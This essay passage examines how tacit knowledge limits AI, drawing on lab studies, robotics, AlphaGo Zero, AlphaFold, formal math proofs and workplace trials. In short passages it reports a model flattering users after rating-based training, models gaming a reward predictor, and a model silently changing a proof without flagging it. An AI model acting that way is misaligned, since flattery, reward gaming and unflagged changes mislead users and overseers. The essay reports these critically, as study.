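Only the last kind might never be explainable, and Collins saw no sign of it in the knowledge that passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general practice of physics. A camera in the Moscow laboratory could have recorded the short thread, the grease from the nose and the days of small adjustments. A system that watched the film would still have had to find out which of these habits mattered, since an expert's routine can include superstitions. It would have needed some trial runs of its own, like the networks that de Haan and colleagues trained.

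The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence in the Russian result, which kept them going through months of failure. As an easy partial substitute for such visits, Collins suggests that scientists publish how many attempts a measurement took them at first and how many it still takes. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, so personal contact was not the only way to succeed.

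### Skills that die with their owners

A skill that exists only in the people who practise it may disappear when they do. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons design. The two sociologists studied the historical record and interviewed designers at the American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore.

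The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence. In 1945, a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but copying the design took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy it. Several British scientists had worked on the original, but the British attempt still took longer than the original had and ended in a significantly different design. By the 1990s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired.

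Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the times alone are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to create a new industry in a country ruined by war. The designers they interviewed may also have had reason to emphasise how much their own judgement mattered. But the British case is harder to explain by a lack of information, since Britain could draw on people who had taken part in the original work.

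"Uninvention" would leave textbook physics intact, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people who wanted only a crude result could get one sooner. But they argue that once the last experienced designers have gone, their successors would have to reinvent much of the skill because they could not look it up. The same could happen in any craft with few practitioners and poor records, such as repairing an obsolete machine. An AI system trained on the surviving documents would be in the successors' position. It might reinvent the skill faster than they could, but the people who first acquired it had nobody to copy either, and learned by building things and seeing what went wrong.

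### A trial with 153 novices

These studies all predate language models, which can answer a beginner's questions at any hour. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use language models as well as the internet and the rest to use only the internet.

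The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks resembled stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that worries biosecurity experts because it could be misused. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use a language model. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

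The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completion rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12% | 27% |
| People who completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
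| People who succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped. If two more people in the language model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The margin of error runs from the models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

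The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a modest harm, though the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. Other results also favored the language model group, which had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

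In the trial, 73 of the 77 people given AI models did not complete the core tasks, so the models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. The result also makes a very large average benefit unlikely for similar novices using the same models, which were leading systems in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week, and the trial does not show what models released since then can do.

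### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

The pattern of results doesn't fit well with the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the low completion rates. Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, because the work depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The researchers therefore expected novices to find it difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor.

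Assembling DNA went much worse, although a large part of that task is choosing the right materials from written information. People who asked a language model requested their materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a review for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that incorrect advice was common, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They say that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If so, part of the obstacle was explicit knowledge that the 2025 models got wrong, and it may already have shrunk. Only another trial could show how much further novices would get with better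 advice.

Tacit knowledge probably did play some part. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey clean technique or the look of healthy cells better than a written answer. It may also matter that 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture, since a typed question does not show a model that the person asking is holding a tool badly. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do clearly better at growing cells.

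### Better on paper

Models had looked far more impressive in written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. People in the trial by Hong and colleagues could use o3 from their first day.

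One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions. They have already noticed what went wrong, left out most of what didn't matter and used the correct terms. A novice at the bench has to do all this before a model can help, and she may not recognise a wrong answer. Collins's mismatched salience appears here again, but now the beginner is the one who doesn't know what to mention, and the model, in the expert's role, can't look around the room.

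Novices benefit more when the whole task is on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with another 2026 study, in which novices did eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

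Newer tests are meant to be closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench has 100 tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw experimental data. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, the company explains that tests based on images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity that scientists deal with every day. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) made 20 tasks from the records of real laboratories. They gave agents everything a laboratory had known at a particular moment, withheld what it did next and asked the agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

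The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom picked the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they already had the knowledge they needed. They had lacked a sense of which fact in the records deserved attention, which an experienced scientist may find hard to put into words. But the score measures agreement with the laboratory's actual decisions, and a different choice might sometimes have been as good. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the 41% could easily be several points too high or too low.

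### Robots that learn from bodies

A machine that does the manual work itself does not have to explain the skill to a novice, but it still has to acquire it. Robots usually learn from video of people at work and from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot's own body.

Monumental's bricklaying robots are a simple example of learning from film. After its interviews with bricklayers had failed, the company noticed a slight vibration of the hand on video. In the terms of Collins's sapphire study, this was unrecognised knowledge. It became explicit once somebody had seen the movement and understood what it did, and the engineers could then program it without training a robot on thousands of examples. Film does not directly show how hard the bricklayer presses, so to find the right force engineers would have to put a sensor under a brick or try different forces and test the bond. La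 Nación's account is only an anecdote about one movement and gives no measurement of how much stronger the robots' walls became.

Most skills involve too many small adjustments for engineers to identify and program one by one, so robotics companies use imitation learning. In teleoperation, a person moves a pair of handles or wears a headset, and a robot copies her movements while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. The company then trains a network to predict the next movement from the images. These recordings fit the robot's body exactly, but every hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

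In April 2025, the American start-up Physical Intelligence described a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Its report, *π0.5*, says the training included only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household work, in roughly 100 homes. The rest came mainly from other robots and the web. The robot still made mistakes, such as failing to work an unfamiliar handle, but it did not need new demonstrations for each home.

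*A VLA That Learns From Experience* (November 2025), from the same company, describes robots that learned first from demonstrations and then by practising tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. People took over when a robot went wrong, and the robot learned from these corrections and from whether each attempt succeeded. Practice made the robots faster and more reliable, as it does human apprentices. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number they completed per hour and roughly halved their failures.

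Video of people is much cheaper to collect than teleoperation data, but human hands differ from robot hands and video contains no joint positions. *EgoScale* (February 2026), by a team led by the chip company NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of video shot from the wearer's point of view, with estimates of how the hands moved. The team trained a model first on this video, then on a much smaller amount of matched data from people and robots. The model controlled a robot hand with 22 movable joints, and its average success rate was 54% better than that of a model without the video training. Its error in predicting hand movements also fell steadily as the hours of video increased.

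Another start-up, Generalist AI, announced in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling real objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. In April 2026, it reported that its latest model, given about an hour of robot data for each task, succeeded 99% of the time on average at a set of tasks where earlier models had managed 64%. The company ran these tests itself, on simple tasks that it selected, but they suggest that a robot may need very little instruction in a new task once it has learned from enough general handling of objects, just as a language model needs few examples after reading a great deal.

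### Information, practice and touch

The obstacles in these cases need different remedies. In some, the learners lacked information that somebody already had. A photograph would have shown the laser builders the length of the wire, and a paragraph could have described Checkhov's short thread and poorer vacuum. An AI system with a camera in enough laboratories could collect much of this information, and might notice differences between two benches that neither group of scientists had thought to mention. But it would meet the same reluctance as the British laser builders did, because a laboratory that answers only the questions it is asked is unlikely to let a rival install a camera.

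Practice is harder to replace with intelligence. Pumping out the air took more than an hour in each of Checkhov's trial runs, and a good crystal then needed about twenty minutes to lose enough vibration for a measurement. A superintelligence could choose better adjustments and might need far fewer runs, but it could not make the crystal lose vibration sooner without spoiling the result. It could run a hundred sets of equipment at once if somebody built them. What one robot learns by practising can also be copied to all the others, whereas the Glasgow physicists had to spend a week in the room with Checkhov.

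In the trial with novices, wrong advice held people back when they assembled DNA, a problem that better models can correct. For producing a virus, the results do not show whether the obstacle was poor advice, poor manual skill or too little time, because participants could attempt that task only after they had successfully grown cells.

*Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control of precision grip* (Johansson and Westling, 1984) reports that people with numbed fingertips could no longer adjust their grip properly to how slippery an object was. They had a lifetime of practice and could see perfectly well, but they could not feel the object starting to slip. Many of today's robots also lack a sense of touch in their fingers and have to judge contact from cameras and the effort in their motors. This is often enough for folding a shirt. For a task that depends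 on feeling a slight slip or a change in resistance, another 20,000 hours of film may add little. It would be better to invest in a glove that records pressure while an expert works and a robot hand that can feel that pressure.

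## Systems that succeeded without human know-how

A machine does not have to learn a skill from people if it can make its own attempts and find out which ones worked. When Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that generating candidates and testing them was enough, he had few examples of a machine reaching expert level this way. There are now several, though most still relied on other kinds of human work.

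### Go without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround the larger area. Strong players often choose a move because it looks right and struggle to say why. The first version of AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned this intuition partly from people. It trained on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

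Its successor used no human games at all. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone:

1. A neural network starts with random numbers inside it. From the current position and the last few before it, the network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
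2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has rarely tried, and it uses *v* to judge where each line of play ends up. The moves it explores most often get the highest values in a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move using π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 or −1.
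4. Training adjusts the network to make (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* smaller, with a small penalty for large weights. The first term brings the predicted result closer to the real one. The second brings the network's first impression of a position closer to the conclusion that the program reached by looking ahead.
5. A better network makes the next round of looking ahead better too, and the cycle repeats.

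AlphaGo Zero improved by training its network to copy the moves it found by looking ahead, which were usually better than the network's initial choices. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need more than 550 years to play that many.

The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, but was losing to it within a day. De Haan and colleagues later found the same pattern in Pong, where a program that predicted moves better played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them in favour of unfamiliar ones. It was slow to master the "ladder", a long chase across the board that human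 beginners learn in their first lessons. So it had found another way to play well rather than simply reconstructing what people know, and its skill is stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read as advice.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly, because a game played inside a computer is a real game of Go. They also determine the winner, and losing a game has no consequence beyond the electricity used.

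### Using the record of other people's experiments

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. To find that shape, a crystallographer usually has to crystallize the protein and then fire X-rays at the crystal. This can take months or years, and growing the crystal is well known to depend on tacit skill.

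DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Jumper, Evans and colleagues explain how in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil their fit unless the other changed too. A network passes information back and forth between the related sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. A second network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms, and the program then refines its answer by feeding it back through the networks.

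In 2020, the organisers of a regular competition asked entrants to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters had determined the shapes but not yet published them. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 still depended on the work of crystallographers. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling since 1971. It later trained on its own most confident predictions for other proteins too, but it could make those only because it had already learned from the archive. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein.

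For protein structures, DeepMind had no equivalent of the rules of Go, because no program could quickly check whether a guessed shape was right. Simulating the physics was too slow and too inexact. AlphaFold 2 learned instead from the Protein Data Bank, which held structures determined over decades of laboratory work. It therefore did without the skill of growing crystals for each new protein, though it relied on what that skill had already produced and could not have learned the skill itself from those data.

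### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have unwritten knowledge too, such as a sense of which approach to a problem is promising, but checking a finished proof doesn't require it. The programming language Lean lets people write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. A month later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. This result, which also came with a Lean proof, covers fluids under an outside force. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that the question remains open for unforced fluids.

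On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 372 was one of the problems posed, the model made progress on about 9% of what it tried. A human mathematician with that record might spend a career on failures, but a system that needs only hours per attempt can fail often and still produce many results. Outsiders could also learn a lot about the method from the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y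 cuestionamientos* (2026).

Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument and two papers that depended on it. All three withdrawn papers came from a group of results without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the unchecked proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

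A Lean check can confirm that a theorem is true without showing whether the written argument for it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a faulty proof. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model had to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², without flagging the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was sound, although the written proof still contained the error.

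Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Someone also has to check that the formal statement at the top of the file matches the question mathematicians were asking, because Lean cannot.

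In late October, OpenAI claimed a result on another famous problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists review it, so the test is once again whether experts are persuaded.

These results also depend more on people than AlphaGo Zero's did. A language model starts with an enormous amount of published mathematics, so it uses what mathematicians wrote down and bypasses only their unwritten sense of direction. Whether it had more than that is disputed. Two mathematicians who were also working on the Navier–Stokes equations alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. In a Scientific American report, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that its full Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method but denied that their work had influenced it. Sutherland writes in Engadget's *OpenAI just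 posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that he would treat claims that a single agent solved these problems from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can run the model.

### Making training code faster

Software is another area where an AI can test its attempts quickly. Whenever the AI company Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

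Programmers who specialize in speeding up code have plenty of tacit knowledge about which parts are slow. Anthropic's model doesn't need to get that knowledge from them, because timing the code shows whether each change helped. The exact figures deserve some caution, since Anthropic tested its own products on a test it designed, and the model had certainly read a lot of human code beforehand. The company also fixed the goal and the checks in advance. It says that people still choose which problems are worth working on, and timing can't show whether they chose well.

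### Changing the warehouse and mapping the road

Engineers can also change the surroundings so that a task no longer requires the skill, which Autor called environmental control. In Amazon's warehouses, no one has to remember where everything is, as a traditional storekeeper does. Workers put each new item in any compartment with room for it and scan it, and a computer records the location. The robots that carry the shelves navigate by coded markers on the floor, in an area that people normally stay out of, so they don't have to make sense of a cluttered aisle or predict where a person will step.

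Amazon had removed the need to know the warehouse, but people still had to take items off the shelves, squeeze new ones in and retrieve whatever fell on the floor. In May 2025, it introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, which the company said could handle about three-quarters of the items in its warehouses; human workers handle the rest.

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, could not rebuild city streets for its cars, so it simplified driving in other ways. Its cars carry passengers only within set areas, which Waymo maps beforehand, down to the kerbs, lane markings and position of each traffic light. The car then only has to work out what has changed and what everyone else on the road is doing. The map contains much of what a local driver knows about an awkward junction, which is an example of what Hayek called knowledge of time and place. Waymo has to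 collect this knowledge city by city with survey vehicles and update it after roadworks.

Waymo also needed records of human driving. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on the equivalent of about 60 days of continuous driving and found that copying the drivers was not enough. Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so their records contain few examples of how to recover. The researchers had to add artificial examples, including some in which the car crashed.

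The redesign reduced Waymo's need for human judgement far more in ordinary driving than in unusual situations. If a car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person, who looks at the camera images and answers while the car continues to drive itself. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that the replies were slow, and some cars sat in the road and blocked traffic.

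### How many trials it takes

Suppose an insurer settles 80% of its water damage claims without a dispute and thinks a new way of handling them would raise that to 85%. The result is easy to check, because a claimant either disputes the settlement or doesn't. But some batches of claims are easier than others by chance, so the insurer needs enough claims to tell a real improvement from luck.

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials of each method is then about

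(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.85 and 0.80, the answer is about 900 trials of each method, or 1,800 in all.

| How the trials run | Time for 1,800 trials |
|---|---|
| One a day | Nearly 5 years |
| One a day in each of 100 places | 18 days |
| 1,000 a second in a simulator | Under 2 seconds |

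A more intelligent system could reduce the number of trials needed. It might propose a better method, and large improvements are easier to detect. If the new method settled 90% of claims, about 200 trials of each method would be enough, though that would still take more than a year at one a day. The system might also measure something more informative than a yes or no, such as how close each claimant came to complaining. But if it had only yes-or-no results and the methods differed by five percentage points, no system, however intelligent, could learn as much from 20 claims as from 1,800.

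Running trials side by side doesn't shorten any one of them. If claimants can dispute a settlement for up to a year, the insurer has to wait a year for the last results, even with a thousand offices taking part.

The simulator avoids the wait, but it would have to predict how real claimants react. If it overstates the new method's results by five points, the insurer will see an improvement that does not exist, and a longer run will only make the false result look more certain. AlphaGo Zero and the models that sped up training code did not face this problem, because each of their trials was an attempt at the real task.

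Even 1,800 real trials might not help with judging whether a claim is honest, since the insurer often has no result to count.

### Experience against thinkism

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think machines will increasingly get their knowledge from trials like these. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality data people have produced, and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond human ability. They expect future agents to act in the world for months or years and learn from the measured effects of what they do. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a tutor from exam results. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated some 100 million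 more by trial and error.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, had objected to a similar hope in his essay *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem such as ageing or cancer by thought alone. Kelly argued that scientists lack data as well as insight, and that experiments on cells and bodies take as long as the biological processes they study. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he added that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that somebody has to check it against reality in real time.

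AlphaFold 2 supports both sides. It predicted protein shapes that would have taken years to find in the laboratory, so thinking replaced many experiments, but it depended on fifty years of earlier experiments. Silver and Sutton don't deny Kelly's point, since they want AI to learn from the consequences of its actions and not from thought alone. They are mainly more optimistic than he is about how quickly it can gather enough of that experience. For a treatment meant to add ten years to a life, Kelly has the stronger case because the trials would take so long.

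Reed (2026) takes the argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, a reply to forecasts that AI systems will soon automate AI research and then quickly become superintelligent at everything, perhaps without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that nobody becomes good at solving problems without a supply of them to practise on. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so training on it is like learning chess from the commentary instead of the games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that people who negotiate start-up funding, unlike programmers, don't leave their work in public archives.

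Reed argues that a system that needs less data to learn would not solve this if the relevant data do not exist. He thinks simulation would not solve it either. Following Hayek, he says people reveal what they want in a market only when they choose, so before a product goes on sale there is no answer to build into a simulator. An isolated AI could keep improving its test scores while learning little that works in the outside world. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait for companies to put AI to work in them.

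*Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an article by David Hugh-Jones in the newsletter Wyclif's Dust, reaches a similar conclusion by considering tacit knowledge. Tasks with right and wrong answers are much scarcer than text, and practice at one may not help with another. Hugh-Jones doubts, for instance, that a trader's unwritten skills at one hedge fund would carry over to a fund with a different approach. He expects AI to master one field after another in a "slow grind".

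Reed exempts coding, because the text of a program is the work itself, and the same reasoning covers mathematics. OpenAI's manuscripts therefore don't refute him, but they show how broad the exemption can be. They also weaken his claim that problems have to come from the outside world. Mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

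Reed's argument is most convincing for work whose success depends on other people's reactions. It is weaker for work with known physics and good measurements, where engineers can build a rough simulator and correct it with a modest number of real trials. How widely this approach would work is one of the main disputes about the speed of AI progress. Reed also says little about general skills that might transfer, such as quickly working out which trial would be most informative. He does argue that developers could not tell which learning method was best without varied real problems to test it on. Developers already have a great many such problems in software and mathematics, but it is an open question whether skill at learning there would carry over to negotiating or running a shop.

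### When approval is the result

No program can check whether a cake or a condolence letter is good, because that depends on whether people enjoy eating the cake and whether the letter comforts the person who receives it.

A machine may still be able to bypass the expert. In principle, it could invent cake recipes without knowing anything that bakers know, but it would need enough people to taste the cakes. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert's prejudgement, which predicts from the recipe that a cake will be nice, and the report of someone who has eaten it, which describes a consequence. A system trained on prejudgements cannot discover a good recipe that the expert would underrate.

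Human ratings, such as those from tasting, take time to collect, so developers often train a second model to predict them. This makes trials faster, but the system may learn to produce answers that score well with the predictor and poorly with people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, using one large model in place of human raters and training smaller models to predict its ratings. When the answers that a predictor scored highest were selected, the large model's score for them followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selected answers had moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given predictor. That score rises until *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, while the predictor's own score keeps rising. Larger predictors, and those trained on more ratings, allowed more improvement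 before the decline. A more capable system that searches harder against the same predictor would reach the decline sooner.

Real approval can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had approved of what they liked in the moment rather than what served them. A system skilled enough at persuasion could also raise its ratings by changing what people approve of, and no one could tell from the ratings alone that it had done so.

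Automatic tests can miss part of what people want, even in software. Reed says that the maintainers of the programs in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic grading accepted. A fix can work but be clumsy or inconsistent with the rest of the program. Mathematicians have made similar complaints about OpenAI's manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of them in his own field and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lean can establish that a theorem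 is true, but mathematicians have to judge whether it is interesting and whether its proof explains anything.

Trials on real people are sometimes quick and easy. A news website with millions of readers can compare two headlines in minutes by counting clicks, though clicks are a poor measure of whether the article was worth reading. Testing the claims clerk's letters to widowers would be much slower. An insurer that sends 300 of them a year would need six years to tell an 85% success rate from an 80% one, even if it found a decent way to ask the recipients. Each failed letter would also hurt somebody in mourning, so the insurer would do better to ask the clerk how to write them.

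## What happens when AI is put to work in organisations

Employers usually introduce AI without first finding out which parts of the work depend on unwritten knowledge. Some staff then work much faster and others slow down. When the results are disappointing, the AI system's lack of tacit or local knowledge is one possible reason, but there are usually several others.

### Passing on the best agents' habits

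Inexperienced staff can gain a great deal from a tool that has learned from their best colleagues. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by online chat for a large company. From late 2020, the company gave them an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that read each conversation and suggested replies. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

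Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare the change in an agent's results when she got it with the change over the same months among colleagues who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

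The developers had trained the tool on the company's past chats and marked the ones that came from top agents, so it could have picked up habits that those agents had never explained. Several results suggest that it passed some of them on. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents with two months in the job who used the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

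The tool also saved typing, which may explain part of the gain. But that would not explain why people stayed faster when the tool was down, or why Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Novices already know how to handle common problems, and the tool's training data contains too few examples of very rare ones. For moderately rare problems, the data contains many more cases than a new agent has seen.

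The study is good evidence that AI can infer what top agents know from their work, but it doesn't show that the agents couldn't have put that knowledge into words, because nobody asked them how much of it they could explain. The tool also pointed agents to technical documents, which are explicit knowledge. Chat transcripts are an unusually complete record of work, since they contain everything the customer and the agent wrote to each other.

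A similar tool may pass on an agent's manner but not her ability to solve customers' problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, in which AI improved the conversations but not the rate at which agents resolved problems, and disrupted the work of the top performers. A transcript shows an agent's polite phrases but may leave out the refund rule or the call to the warehouse on which the solution depended.

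### Programmers who know their own code

Experienced programmers working on familiar code had a very different result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

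Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, most of which took an hour or two. For each of the 246 tasks, a computer randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

In a trial, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when AI was available, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

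The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They already knew the code well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. The fifth was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

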